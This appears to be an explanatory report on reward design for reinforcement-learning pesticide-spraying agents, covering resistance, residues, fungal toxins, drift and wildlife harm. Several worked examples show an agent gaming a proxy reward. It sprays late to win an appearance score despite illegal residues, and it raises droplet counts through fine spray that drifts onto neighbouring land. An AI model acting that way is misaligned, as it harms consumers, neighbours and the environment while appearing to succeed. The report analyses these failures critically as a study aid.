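| 1st | 0.01% | 90.0% |
| 2nd | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 3rd | 1% | 89.1% |
| 4th | 9% | 81.8% |
| 5th | 50% | 45.0% |

If the agent sprayed once a year, its reward would barely change for three years and would collapse in the fifth. By then most of the damage would be done, so an agent that learns only from recent results would learn too late to prevent it.

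Pest resurgence and resistance can occur together. *Predatory dynamics in susceptible and resistant Eriopis connexa populations* (2025) describes how an insecticide can fail against resistant aphids while still killing the ladybirds and other natural enemies that eat them.

Frequent spraying speeds up selection for resistance, and low prices encourage frequent spraying. *An Individual-Based Model of the Evolution of Pesticide Resistance in Heterogeneous Environments* (Stratonovitch, Elias and colleagues, 2014) describes this in the pollen beetle, a pest of oilseed rape. British guidelines advised spraying an ordinary winter-sown crop at 15 beetles per plant, but many growers were reluctant to count beetles and sprayed at lower numbers, partly because pyrethroid insecticides were so cheap. Pyrethroid resistance in the beetle was first reported in 1999 and has since spread across northern Europe.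 An agent whose reward counts only crop value and chemical cost would have the same incentive as those growers, since a cheap chemical lowers the break-even probability.

In a simulated landscape, Stratonovitch and colleagues found that resistance developed faster with spraying on fixed dates than with spraying when pest numbers exceeded a threshold. Unsprayed patches can slow resistance by sheltering susceptible insects, which then breed with resistant ones. Leaving part of a field untreated may therefore have a benefit that a single-season reward doesn't include.

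Growers may respond to resistance by spraying more. By 2012, they reported that glyphosate had become less effective on about 40% of American soybean land. According to Livingston and colleagues, growers added other herbicides on 71% of that affected land and used more glyphosate on 39% of it.

Alternating between chemicals, though commonly advised, doesn't always work. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles* simulated Johnsongrass, a fast-spreading weed, and found that alternating two herbicides slowed its regrowth but didn't reduce the risk of resistance compared with using one. The paper also cites a field experiment in which black-grass, a major weed of British cereals, was on average 59% less dense after seven years of yearly rotation than after repeated use of one type of herbicide.

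### High doses or low doses?

Official guidance is for growers to use the full label dose to slow resistance. The reasoning is based on most insects carrying two copies of each gene. If 0.1% of all copies in a population confer resistance, about 2,000 insects in a million have one resistant copy and only one insect has two. If one resistant copy gives only partial protection, a high enough dose kills nearly all the insects that have just one, which removes most of the resistant copies from the population.

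Helps, Paveley and van den Bosch (2017) argue in *Identifying circumstances under which high insecticide dose increases or decreases resistance selection* that sprays rarely reach such a dose. Regulators set the label dose at the minimum that works reliably, typically 80 to 90% control in 80 to 90% of trials. The invented figures below show why the difference between the two doses matters.

| Dose | Survivors with no resistant copy | Survivors with one copy | Advantage of one copy |
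|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 30% | 80% | 2.7 times |
| Full label | 10% | 50% | 5 times |
| Extreme | 0.1% | 0.1% | none |

Raising the dose from half to full strengthens selection for resistance here, and only an extreme dose removes it. Helps and colleagues simulated the peach-potato aphid, the pollen beetle and the western flower thrips, and in all three a lower dose slowed resistance. The full dose did better mainly when it was highly effective, a single copy of the resistance gene gave little protection, and susceptible insects kept arriving from outside. They also point out that the official argument for full doses does not apply to aphids that reproduce by cloning, because an insect with two resistant copies passes both to all its offspring.

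The case for high doses is stronger when resistance comes from many genes that each have a small effect. A low dose lets insects with one or two weak resistance genes survive and breed, and their descendants can combine these genes into strong resistance. *Delaying quantitative resistance to pesticides and antibiotics* found in a model that weaker selection sped up this kind of resistance when growers used several pesticides together or one after another, but that dose made little difference with other ways of deploying them. *Simulating dynamic insecticide selection pressures for resistance management in mosquitoes* (Hobbs and Hastings, 2025) also assumed many genes and found that full-dose mixtures performed best. Its model covers bed nets and house spraying, where insecticides last for months or years, so the result may not apply to crops.

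Experiments have not settled the dispute. Helps and colleagues found no experiments that tested how dose affects insecticide resistance. *Are Efficient-Dose Mixtures a Solution to Reduce Fungicide Load* reports a laboratory experiment in which reduced fungicide doses selected strains of a fungus that could resist the full dose, even for one fungicide to which resistance never emerged at the full dose. But the reduced doses were too low to control disease in the field, and the paper does not claim to resolve the dispute.

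A spraying strategy that slows resistance can also give a smaller harvest. *Coupling machine learning and epidemiological modelling to characterise optimal fungicide doses* found that, in its model, higher doses often select more strongly for resistance yet can still give better yields because they control the disease better. The best dose depended on how many years the programme had to last. A designer who penalises high doses can't assume that the penalty also slows resistance, because its effect depends on the pest's genetics, which are often unknown. For the spotted-wing drosophila, a fruit fly that attacks soft fruit, *On the formulation and analysis of a stage-structured eco-evolutionary model* (2026) had to assume values for both the strength of selection and the protection given by one resistant copy of a gene.

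### A planner that looked up to three weeks ahead

Hackett and Bonsall (2019), in *Insect pest control, approximate dynamic programming*, directly tested how resistance depends on how far ahead a program plans. Their program plans with a complete and exact model of the pest instead of learning by trial and error. But it minimises a total cost, just as a reinforcement learning agent maximises a total reward, so the result is relevant to reinforcement learning too.

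The hypothetical pest's young feed inside the fruit or stem, where insecticide cannot reach them. The adults can be sprayed but do no damage. A single gene determines resistance. Insects with two resistant copies are immune, and those with two susceptible copies have no protection. The protection from one resistant copy varies between runs from none (recessive resistance) through half (additive) to complete (dominant). At the start, 30, 50 or 70% of the gene copies are resistant, and even 30% would worry a real grower.

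Each week for 16 weeks, the manager can do nothing, spray, or release genetically modified males at one of six ratios, from 1 to 20 per wild male. The released males carry a gene that kills their daughters but spares their sons. They also carry two copies of the susceptible gene, so their surviving sons spread susceptibility through the population. A spray costs 4,000 and works at once, though its strength halves about every two days. Releasing ten males for each of the 10,000 wild males present at the start would cost 300, but it takes a generation to reduce the number of egg-laying females.

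The goal is to minimise the cost of these actions plus the crop damage over the season. Considering all 16 weeks at once would take too much computation, so the program uses a *look-ahead policy*:

1. At the start of a week, it simulates the possible sequences of actions for that week and the next H weeks.
2. It finds the sequence with the lowest total cost.
3. It carries out only the first action, discards the rest of the plan, and repeats the process a week later.

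Hackett and Bonsall compared H = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The longest plan, H = 3, covers four weeks, so with eight possible actions a week there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sequences.

In every scenario, planning ahead by any amount cost less than not planning ahead (H = 0). With the standard pest, each extra week of planning lowered the cost further. The longer plans used fewer, better-timed sprays and more releases of pests carrying the modified gene, and the pest population ended up less resistant. When the gene killed daughters before they could feed, the releases reduced damage sooner and the program sprayed even less. With a second version of the pest, in which more of the young survived, the program sprayed more often.

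The lower resistance was a by-product of releases, which were the cheaper choice over several weeks and also diluted the resistant genes. No policy was strongly directed at eliminating resistance. When resistance was partly dominant and sprays began to lose their effect, the program tended to spray more, as many soybean growers did. It switched decisively to releases only when resistance was both dominant and common.

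If early sprays had left a small but largely resistant population, the program did nothing about it late in the season. A population that small could do little damage before week 16, and the objective did not include the cost of useless sprays the following year.

Hackett and Bonsall give two explanations: a planner that minimises cost will tolerate some resistance, and a three-week planning horizon is too short to capture the later cost of resistance. Even a planner whose horizon covered all 16 weeks would not account for resistance remaining at the end, because the objective stops there. The planning horizon and the period the objective covers are separate settings, and both have to be long enough.

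They suggest two changes, neither of which they tested. The first is to add a penalty whenever resistance passes a set level. The second is to fix the spraying schedule for each season and have the program decide on releases once a season, so that H = 3 would mean three seasons. Their program was also given the exact number of insects and level of resistance, which a real manager would have to estimate from samples.

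### When neighbours share the pest

Even an agent with a long horizon may ignore resistance if most of the cost falls on other farms. In the earlier example, a spray saves 10 now and costs 15 next season. If five equal farms share one population of flying insects, each farm bears a fifth of that cost, or 3. At γ = 0.9, an agent on one farm values spraying at 10 − 0.9 × 3 = 7.3, so it sprays. It would still spray with no discounting. But if all five agents spray, each farm saves 10 now and loses 15 next season, which is worth 10 − 0.9 × 15 = −3.5.

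Training the agent in a simulator of a single isolated farm would hide this conflict, because the agent would bear the full cost of 15 and learn to hold off. That restraint would benefit the district, but if the four neighbours sprayed anyway, the farmer who paid for the agent would lose 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, compared with 3.5 if the agent had sprayed too.

Economists call this kind of resource a *common pool*. Choices' *Are community based approaches to manage herbicide resistance wisdom or folly* explains that farmers share an interest in keeping weeds susceptible, but each has an incentive to use the herbicide now, much as each has an incentive to pump groundwater from a shrinking aquifer. If the pest stays on one farm, so does the harm from resistance, and a longer planning horizon may be enough. Insects that move between farms are harder to manage. In simulations by Helps and colleagues,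 when insects moved both into and out of the treated fields, resistance developed inside and outside those fields at every dose.

For glyphosate, the conflict seems milder than in the five-farm example. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that animals, equipment, people, wind and water carry resistant seeds between fields. In its 20-year projections, growers who managed resistance generally earned more than those who ignored it, whatever their neighbours did. *Corn and soybean returns are highest* reports that they earned the most when their neighbours managed it too, 18 to 20% more than where everyone ignored it. Livingston and colleagues found that seeds from a neighbour who ignored resistance could cost growers who managed it more than growers who did not. A long-horizon agent might therefore still choose to manage resistance, but it would gain less from doing so if its neighbours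 ignored it.

One solution is to train the agents in a district on their combined return, so that this return again includes the full cost of 15. This requires farms to share data and agree on how to divide the gains. Some soybean growers in Arkansas and North Carolina already cooperate against resistant weeds without such software. Regulators can also limit pesticide use on every farm.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency requires growers of Bt crops, which produce their own insecticide, to plant a *refuge*, an area of ordinary crop where susceptible insects can survive. *Insights from agriculture for the management of insecticide resistance in disease vectors* explains that compliance is difficult to achieve without outside pressure because each farmer pays for the refuge while everyone nearby benefits. Seed companies must check that farmers comply and can temporarily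 stop selling Bt seed to those who don't.

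## Harm to food, people and the environment

Pest resurgence and pesticide resistance eventually cost money, either to the farmer who sprayed or to a neighbour. Spraying can also harm wildlife and the people who eat the crop, live near the field or handle the chemical. These harms often don't reduce the yield, so a reward based on crop value doesn't include them.

Some of the spray from a nozzle lands on the crop, some lands on the soil, and some drifts away. A spraying robot can measure how much liquid leaves the tank but usually not where it goes. No electronic controller can detect a change in the spray pattern (Ozkan, 2020, *Best Practices for Effective and Efficient Pesticide Application*). The monitoring figures below describe pesticide use in general, and nobody appears to have traced any of the harm in this section to a learning agent.

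### Residues and the wait before harvest

A *maximum residue limit*, called a tolerance in the United States, is the highest legal concentration of a pesticide in or on a food. Regulators base it on field trials that follow the product's approved instructions, and they authorise it only after assessing the risk to consumers.

The *pre-harvest interval*, the legal wait between the last spraying and harvest, gives the residue time to break down. *Foliar Fungicide Efficacy Ratings for Wheat Disease Management 2026* (Andersen Onofre and De Wolf, 2026) lists intervals of 30, 35 or 45 days for some wheat fungicides and restricts others by growth stage. An agent would need a reliable harvest date to follow the intervals and a way to recognise the growth stage to follow the other restrictions.

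Residues often fall by roughly the same proportion each day. If a spray leaves a deposit C₀ with a half-life of h days, the residue after t days is

C = C₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Suppose the deposit is 4 milligrams per kilogram of fruit (mg/kg), the half-life is five days and the legal limit is 0.5 mg/kg. The residue falls to 2 after five days, 1 after ten and 0.5 after 15, so the grower has to wait 15 days.

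If the agent sprays again on day 5, it adds 4 mg/kg to the 2 mg/kg that remain, for a total of 6 mg/kg. The residue then takes about 3.6 half-lives, or 18 days from the second spray, to fall to the legal limit of 0.5 mg/kg. A grower who waited only 15 days would pick fruit with 0.75 mg/kg, 50% above the limit.

Doubling a single dose adds one half-life to the wait, making it 20 days. If weather lengthened the half-life from five days to seven, fruit picked 15 days after a single normal spray would carry about 0.9 mg/kg. A pre-harvest interval assumes the dose and number of treatments on the label, so it gives little assurance when an agent exceeds either. The agent's camera would not detect the excess residue, because fruit at 0.9 mg/kg looks the same as fruit at 0.5 mg/kg.

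### Why an agent rewarded for appearance would spray late

Suppose an agent's reward at harvest is a score for unblemished fruit, minus 1 point for each spray. A spray protects the fruit for ten days. Ripening fruit rots more easily, so each unprotected day lowers the score by 3 points during the last ten days before harvest and by 1 point during the ten days before that. The deposit and half-life are the same as before, and all the figures are invented.

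| Timing of a single spray | Reward gained | Residue at harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before harvest | 9 | 0.25 mg/kg |
| 15 days before | 19 | 0.5 mg/kg |
| 10 days before | 29 | 1 mg/kg |
| 5 days before | 14 | 2 mg/kg |

The agent gets the highest reward by spraying 10 days before harvest, which leaves twice the legal limit of pesticide residue on the fruit. If it could spray twice, it would add a treatment 20 days before harvest, raising the reward to 38 and the residue to 1.25 mg/kg.

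The appearance score is accurate here, since the fruit does have fewer blemishes. But a fungicide that protects the fruit's surface works only while enough of it remains there, so the spray timing that protects best at harvest tends to leave a high residue.

### What inspectors find on food

The latest European results, for 2024, are in *The 2024 European Union report on pesticide residues in food*, which Medina Pastor, Carrasco Cabrera and colleagues (2026) compiled for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). The American figures for the same year come from USDA's *Pesticide Data Program Annual Summary* (2025).

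| Programme | Samples | No measurable residue | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, random samples of 12 common foods | 9,842 | 43.1% | 2.4% |
| EU, all national programmes | 86,449 | 58.4% | 3.3% |
| EU, extra checks on suspect imports | 39,433 | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| United States | 9,872 | 42.3% | 0.77% |

The second row includes the random samples and others that inspectors deliberately took from foods more likely to have residues. Another 3.7% of the American samples contained a pesticide with no tolerance set for that food, so the American and European rates aren't directly comparable.

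European authorities take legal action only if a sample is still above the limit after they allow for the laboratory's margin of error. By that test, 1.2% of the random samples and 1.8% of those in the national programmes were non-compliant. The rate for suspect imports was 3.6%, and EFSA's *Pesticide residues in food* reports that inspectors kept those batches off the market.

Food above the legal residue limit is not necessarily dangerous. Regulators set each limit to cover at least about 95% of the residues expected when growers follow the instructions, so a small share of properly treated crops will exceed it. The risk to health depends on how toxic the pesticide is and how much of it a person eats. Toxicologists usually estimate a safe intake for people by dividing the highest dose that had no observed harmful effect in animals by 100.

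Suppose the resulting safe intake is 0.05 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 60 kg adult who eats 300 grams of fruit with a residue of 1 mg/kg takes in 0.005 mg per kilogram of body weight, and a 12 kg child who eats the same portion takes in 0.025. Both are below the safe intake, even though the residue is twice the legal limit. With a more toxic pesticide whose safe intake is 0.02, the same portion would exceed the safe intake for the child but not for the adult.

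EFSA judged the risk from individual pesticides to be low. For 333 of the 334 substances in its long-term assessment, the estimated chance that a consumer would exceed the safe intake was below one in a million. The exception was the fungicide pyrimethanil, for which the chance was between 0.2 and 1.2% in seven of the 30 population groups. EFSA assessed each substance separately, although 35% of the random samples contained more than one. In earlier assessments of combined effects on the nervous system, the thyroid and the development of the face and skull, EFSA did not find exposure above the regulators' threshold for concern.

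These figures are reassuring about current farming, but they don't show what would happen if an agent learned to spray late. An agent with a poorly designed reward could make three mistakes that Medina Pastor and colleagues list among the causes of excess residues: using too high a dose, treating too often and ignoring pre-harvest intervals.

Residue monitoring would probably not correct such an agent. American inspectors take their samples close to the consumer, mostly at distribution centres, and laboratories rinse the food before testing it. By then the season's spraying is over. The samples are also sparse, with only a few thousand for the whole country. An agent could learn from residues only if somebody tested the crop it sprayed before harvest, or if its simulator modelled how residues decay.

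### Fungal toxins when treatment is missing or late

Food with no pesticide residue can still be unsafe. *Fusarium* head blight, or scab, is a fungal disease that infects the heads of wheat and other cereals, mainly around flowering, and can leave the toxin deoxynivalenol (DON) in the grain. *Effects of Fungicides and Nontarget Pesticides on Accumulation of the Mycotoxin Deoxynivlenol* (Ju, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that eating too much contaminated wheat can cause vomiting, diarrhoea and anaemia, and can slow growth. In the Chinese surveys it cites, the share of wheat with more than 1 mg/kg of DON ranged from 4.6% to 70%. *Stability and Efficacy of Fungicides Registered for Organic and Commercial Wheat Production* (Meszlényi, Ács and colleagues, 2026) estimates that head blight affects about 200 million tons of grain a year worldwide.

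The right fungicide usually reduces the disease and the toxin deoxynivalenol (DON), though estimates of the effect vary widely. The review *Factors Influencing Deoxynivalenol Accumulation in Small Grain Cereals* describes an analysis of more than 100 American trials, in which the two best products cut disease by up to 52% and DON by up to 45%. *The Mechanisms of Developing Fungicide Resistance in Fusarium graminearum* (2024) cites reductions of 77% and 89%. An agent that never sprayed would leave the crop without this protection.

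In Fusarium Focus (2026), an American newsletter on the disease, Phil Needham, who teaches wheat management, says some growers already skip the fungicide when costs are high. He expects lower yields and more DON without a good treatment at flowering. An agent penalized too heavily for using pesticide would have the same incentive to skip it.

A reward for yield would reflect some of the damage, because head blight also reduces the harvest. But the reward would be the same for a tonne of grain contaminated with DON as for a tonne of clean grain. A reward based on the sale price would reflect the contamination if the buyer tests for DON and pays less for contaminated loads.

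Timing is difficult because the treatment has to be applied during flowering, before the disease is easy to see. An agent that waited for a camera to detect blighted heads would usually spray too late. By then, harvest might also be too close to use a product with a 30-day pre-harvest interval.

The spray must also reach the right part of the plant. Ozkan explains that head blight has to be treated on the head, but nozzles pointing straight down leave most of the fungicide on the leaves or the ground. Nozzles that point forward, at 30 to 45 degrees below the horizontal, work better for this disease. An agent rewarded for the amount of liquid on the leaves could earn a high reward while leaving the heads almost unprotected.

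### Less visible disease, but not less toxin

A camera that scores blighted heads is a useful guide to the toxin DON only if DON levels rise and fall with the symptoms. *Role of Fungicides, Application of Nozzle Types, and the Resistance Level* (Mesterházy, Tóth and colleagues, 2011) reports that fungicides containing tebuconazole regularly cut symptoms by about 80% in Hungarian field tests, with a corresponding fall in toxin.

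A treatment can reduce the disease more than it reduces the toxin. *Climate-stressed crop mycobiomes as pre-harvest sentinels of human mycotoxin exposure* (2026) describes a Polish trial of a yeast that competes with the fungus. Two heavy applications cut disease severity by 79.9%, but cut the toxin DON by at most 59.9%. Many studies of biological treatments do not measure the toxin, according to *Endophytic fungi as sustainable tools for Fusarium head blight control in cereals* (2026).

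Strobilurins, the fungicides that can keep leaves green for longer, may increase the toxin DON. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of QoI and DMI Fungicide Combinations* (Paul, Bradley and colleagues, 2018) combined field trials from 17 American states. Programmes that used only strobilurins left more DON on average than no treatment, and the risk was greatest when growers sprayed after the heads had emerged. Triazoles applied at early flowering gave the best control of both disease and toxin. Using a strobilurin earlier and then a triazole at flowering worked better than a strobilurin alone but worse than a triazole alone.

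*Factors Influencing Deoxynivalenol Accumulation in Small Grain Cereals* describes Italian trials in which mixtures of triazoles and strobilurins controlled head blight, but in wet conditions the treated wheat contained more of the toxin deoxynivalenol (DON) than untreated wheat. Researchers in Hungary and China also found more DON after spraying azoxystrobin, a strobilurin, and carbendazim, an older fungicide of another type. These results concern particular products and conditions, and there is stronger evidence that a well-timed triazole lowers both disease and toxin.

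An agent choosing between products could easily get this wrong. Andersen Onofre and De Wolf rate strobilurins as very good or excellent against several leaf diseases, and warn that they may raise DON in grain damaged by head blight. An agent rewarded for green, spotless leaves could therefore prefer them in a wet year, when the risk of DON is high. (This is an inference from the trials, which did not involve an agent.)

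Too low a dose is another possible cause. Ju and colleagues grew the fungus in flasks and added epoxiconazole, a triazole, at concentrations that had slowed its growth on plates by 10, 50 or 90%. DON *per gram of fungus* rose by 44 to 75%. Total DON matters more for food, and it also depends on how much fungus survives. If growth in the flasks slowed by the same percentages as on plates, the lowest dose would raise total DON by at least 30% (0.9 × 1.44 ≈ 1.3), while the highest would cut it by more than 80% (0.1 × 1.75 ≈ 0.18).

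On this rough calculation, a weak dose could be worse than none. The commentary *Trichodiene* (2026) reports that many fungicides in this family raise levels of the toxin DON at doses too low to kill the fungus, although triazoles remain the most effective chemical control. However, flask experiments are a poor guide to what happens in fields. Ju and colleagues traced the rise in DON to hydrogen peroxide, which the fungus releases under stress, but the extra peroxide that pesticides caused in living wheat did not raise DON. Only a grain test could therefore show whether an agent that halved the field dose to save pesticide had increased the toxin.

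### Drift

Wind can carry fine droplets well beyond the field. Ozkan considers it impossible to eliminate this drift, but growers can reduce it by using coarser droplets, keeping the nozzles close to the crop and waiting for better weather.

Finer droplets cover a leaf more evenly but blow away more easily. A droplet with half the diameter has an eighth of the volume, so the same amount of liquid makes eight times as many droplets. If the reward counts droplets per square centimetre of crop, an agent can raise it by increasing the pressure, which makes the droplets smaller. Water-sensitive paper placed among the leaves would record the better coverage but not the spray that blew away.

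Drift can make a neighbour's crop illegal to sell, even if the agent's own harvest passes every residue test. Medina Pastor and colleagues name spray from adjacent fields as one cause of excess residues, and their examples include a herbicide on kale and a fungicide on cherries. The neighbour may not have permission to use the product, in which case the limit can be very low. The EU applies a default limit of 0.01 mg/kg to pesticides that have no specific limit. If 1% of the earlier deposit of 4 mg/kg reached a crop under that default, the crop would carry 0.04 mg/kg, four times the limit.

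A robot with a wind gauge can estimate when drift is likely, but measuring how much pesticide leaves the field requires collectors outside it. These measurements affect the agent only if the reward includes them.

### Rivers and groundwater

Rain can wash pesticide off a field into streams or carry it down through the soil. The European Environment Agency reports that 19 to 27% of monitored river water bodies had at least one pesticide above its effect threshold in each year from 2013 to 2023. The herbicides MCPA, terbuthylazine and metolachlor and the insecticide imidacloprid exceeded their thresholds most often. In groundwater, 11 to 18% of water bodies exceeded the quality standard for at least one pesticide. These shares are higher than in earlier editions of the agency's indicator, but the agency changed its method, so the difference isn't evidence that pollution increased.

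The European standard for a pesticide in groundwater is 0.1 micrograms per litre. One gram is enough to bring 10,000 cubic metres of clean water, about four Olympic swimming pools, up to that level. A sprayer may use hundreds of grams on a hectare, so a loss too small to notice in the tank or in the yield can still be enough to put groundwater over the limit.

An agent that receives weather forecasts might learn not to spray before heavy rain, because rain washes the chemical off the crop before it has worked. This also gives the river some protection from runoff. But a herbicide that acts through the soil may need some rain to reach the weeds' roots, so the most profitable time to spray may not be the safest for the river. In either case, the agent has no sensor in the river, and groundwater pollution may appear years after its last reward for that season.

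### Bees and other wildlife

Pesticides also harm species other than their targets. *Pesticides have negative effects on non-target organisms* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) pools research on plants, animals and microorganisms. The analysis covers 1,705 papers, 471 active ingredients and 830 species, according to *Pesticides have greater impacts on animals, plants, and microorganisms than previously thought* (Leibniz Institute for the Analysis of Biodiversity Change, 2025). This breadth makes it good evidence that such harm is common, but a pooled result doesn't predict the effect of one spray in one field.

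The choice of pesticide strongly affects how many beneficial animals, such as spiders and lacewings, are killed. *Biopesticides vs conventional synthetic pesticides* (2026) compared these deaths across 16 papers and found that conventional pesticides killed 56.2% of the animals on average, while biopesticides killed 23.5%. Some of the conventional products are old, including endosulfan, which many countries have banned, so the gap may be smaller for products sold today. An agent rewarded only for low pest numbers would ignore these deaths.

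The evidence on pollinators is more mixed. The review *Can Native Vegetation in Agroecosystems Provide a Net Benefit for Pollinators* (2026) covers studies of whether wild plants near crops expose insects to dangerous amounts of pesticide. In these studies, the highest concentrations of neonicotinoids in the plants that monarch caterpillars eat were 10 to 130 times lower than the level that kills a tenth of the caterpillars over long exposure. For honey bees, all but one of the chemicals assessed stayed below the American regulator's level of concern. These measurements are for plants around fields, and a bee that visits a flowering crop during spraying may receive much more pesticide.

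Honey provides a partial record of the pesticides bees encounter. Of the 1,540 European honey samples that Medina Pastor and colleagues report for 2024, 84% had no measurable residue and 0.8% were non-compliant. The most common pesticide was acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid. Beekeepers themselves use two of the other most common ones, amitraz and coumaphos, against mites, so residues in honey do not reflect field spraying alone.

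UKCEH, a British ecological research centre, is using honey bee colonies to track pesticide risks across England and give early warning of new problems. Bees may forage several kilometres from the hive, so a regulator could notice a weakened colony without knowing which field was responsible. An agent would also need to avoid spraying while bees are active, but a camera trained to find weeds or leaf spots may not recognise a bee.

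### Neighbours and workers

About 4% of people in France live within 200 metres of a vineyard. ANSES's *PestiRiv* (2025), a study by two French health agencies, measured pesticide exposure in 1,946 adults and 742 children. Some lived within 500 metres of vines, and others more than a kilometre from any crop. The researchers tested urine, hair, air and household dust for 56 substances.

Pesticide concentrations in urine were 15 to 45% higher near vines. Among people in wine-growing areas, they were up to 60% higher during the spraying season than outside it. Pesticide concentrations in household dust were also higher near vines, by a few percent to more than 1,000% depending on the substance. Exposure increased with the amount of pesticide on nearby vines and with proximity to them.

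The study measured exposure, not illness. ANSES says the results alone cannot determine the health risk, because the agencies had not yet compared them with toxicity thresholds. But they do show that pesticides sprayed in the field reach people's homes. A reward for using fewer kilograms would count a kilogram sprayed beside a house the same as one sprayed in the middle of the vineyard.

Workers can receive higher doses because they handle the concentrated product. According to USDA, the US Environmental Protection Agency sets standards to protect them from exposure on the job. Residue tests on food do not measure that exposure.

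A robot can reduce the driver's exposure to pesticide, but people still have to fill the tank, clear blocked nozzles and later enter the field to prune or pick. An agent that sprays more often creates more of this work. Its log would record the extra refills, but any illness might take years to appear and would be recorded in a medical file, if at all.

### Which harms can be measured in time?

| Harm | When it appears | Where | How to measure it |
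|---|---|---|---|
| Excess residue | By harvest | On the crop | Laboratory test of the crop |
| Fungal toxin | Weeks after a missed or poor treatment | In the grain | Grain test, with symptoms as a rough guide |
| Drift | Within minutes | Beyond the field edge | Collectors outside the field |
| Water pollution | Days to years | Downstream or underground | Water samples, hard to trace to one field |
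| Loss of bees and predators | Hours to seasons | In the field and around it | Repeated counts or colony monitoring |
| Human exposure | From the same day | Homes and farmyards | Urine, air or dust samples |
| Human illness | Sometimes years later | Among workers and neighbours | Long health studies |

A grower can test the treated crop for pesticide residues and the fungal toxin DON, and could include the results in the agent's reward at the end of the season. The results would come too late for the agent to prevent harm that season, and it would have very few of them to learn from. But testing can keep a contaminated load out of the food supply.

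Spray drift appears quickly, but outside the area the agent normally observes. Its main causes are easier to measure than the harm, because the machine can record wind, pressure, nozzle height and distance from a house before it sprays. The main causes of residues are also easier to measure than the harm, because the dose, the number of treatments and the days left until harvest are known in advance.

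Water pollution, declining bee populations and illness are the hardest harms to link to a single spraying decision. A river receives runoff from many farms, and people come into contact with pesticides from several sources. Waiting for measurements of these harms would give an agent almost no useful feedback on an individual spray, so protection has to depend on information available to the machine and its operator before spraying.

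## Penalties that put a price on harm

If a machine can estimate the harm from a treatment before it sprays, a designer can charge the agent for that harm. The simplest way is to add one term to the reward:

r = crop value − pesticide cost − w × estimated harm

The weight w sets how much the reward falls for each unit of harm. In the running example, the crop on a square is worth V = 50, a treatment costs c = 1, and it does harm worth d = 9 outside the field. The penalty wd raises the break-even probability from c/V to (c + wd)/V.

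| Weight w | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 6 | 110% |

At w = 0, the agent sprays even when the probability of an infestation is very low. At w = 6, it never sprays, even when it is certain of an infestation, because spraying would require a probability of at least 110%. A badly chosen w can therefore cause either overspraying or underspraying, even if the rest of the formula is sensible.

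The margin for error is smaller when the pest is less destructive. If an infestation destroys 30% of the crop, a treatment saves at most 15, and the agent stops spraying altogether once w exceeds 14/9, or about 1.6. If the designer overestimated the outside harm by 60%, the agent would never treat this pest.

The right weight in this example is 1 only because the harm is already in the same units as the crop. In practice, a designer starts with grams of drift or a count of dead bees, so w also has to convert these into money.

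### Weights chosen by trial and error

Researchers who train spraying agents mostly choose their reward weights by experiment. In *Automatic Path Planning for Spraying Drones Based on Deep Q-Learning*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried three sets of rewards for a drone in a simulated hillside orchard, with advice from agricultural experts. A severely infested cell earned 15 in the first set, 80 in the second and 150 in the third, while the penalty for flying into high terrain or out of the orchard was 10 in all three.

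Only the rewards grew, so the penalty for hitting an obstacle fell from two-thirds of the reward for a severe cell to one-fifteenth. Multiplying every reward and penalty by ten would have left the best route unchanged. Huang and colleagues continued with the third set, which gave the smoothest training curve, but a smooth curve is weak evidence of how well the drone treated the trees.

They also warn that too large a gap between rewards and penalties could make the drone ignore slight or moderate infestations. Even with the chosen values, the drone skipped one or two severely infested cells when the map included terrain height. None of the three sets of values included a penalty for using pesticide.

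The units of each term matter too. Hao and colleagues' system recommended drone settings for a real wheat field. They trained it to minimise the squared error in the deposit on the leaves plus a weighted sum of four squared settings: spray volume, droplet size, speed and height. The paper does not give the weights. A droplet size of 150 micrometres squares to 22,500 and a height of 2 metres to 4, so with equal weights the droplet term would be far larger than the height term unless the software rescaled the numbers first.

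That droplet term penalizes the system for using coarse droplets, which drift less than fine ones. This concern comes from interpreting the formula, and the field trial showed no obvious sign of the problem. The recommended droplets ranged from 105 to 165 micrometres, compared with a usual setting of 110, and about a third less spray reached the ground.

Choosing reward weights by trial is normal in drone research. *GustPilot* (2026), which presents a controller that flies a drone through gates in gusty wind, also picked its weights in preliminary simulations and then kept them fixed. The method suits that task because a simulator shows whether the drone crashed. But a designer can't learn from trial runs, however many, how heavily to penalize polluting a stream.

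### Drones that pay more for drift in strong wind

A few designers have made the weight depend on conditions. Rodinkov and Savitskiy (2025), in *Adaptive Technologies in Unmanned Agricultural Systems*, used the PPO algorithm to train a simulated spraying drone with two penalties that grow with the wind:

r = −α × (dosing error) − β × (spray lost outside the field)

α = α₀(1 + k₁ × wind speed)

β = β₀(1 + k₂ × wind speed)

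The dosing error is the squared difference between the intended and actual dose at each point, summed over the field. Squaring makes one badly overdosed spot count more than several slightly overdosed ones. It also makes an underdose count as much as an overdose of the same size, although the two rarely do equal harm.

The drone can change its speed, height and flow rate. Rodinkov and Savitskiy first trained it in light wind and then added gusts. In a second paper, *Інтеграція адаптивних моделей навчання з підкріпленням у керування аграрними дронами* (2025), they added a penalty for navigation errors and tested stronger winds. The table gives the share of spray lost in each simulation, compared with a drone with fixed settings.

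| Wind (m/s) | First paper, fixed | First paper, trained | Second paper, fixed | Second paper, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 10.1% | 7% |
| 6 | 25% | 14% | 22.3% | 13.6% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 31% | 21.5% |
| 14 | not tested | not tested | 39.8% | 27.7% |

The trained drone lost less spray at every wind speed, but it is much less clear that the wind-dependent weights caused this, because neither paper compares them with fixed weights. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, both penalties grow by the same factor, and the best compromise between them at a given wind speed does not change. The drone would behave differently only if it could postpone part of the job until the wind dropped. To give drift more weight than dosing in a strong wind, k₂ has to be larger than k₁, but the first paper, which introduces them, gives no values for either.

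Rodinkov and Savitskiy acknowledge that their wind model is simplified and leaves out the air that the propellers push down, which affects where droplets land. Field trials could therefore give quite different losses.

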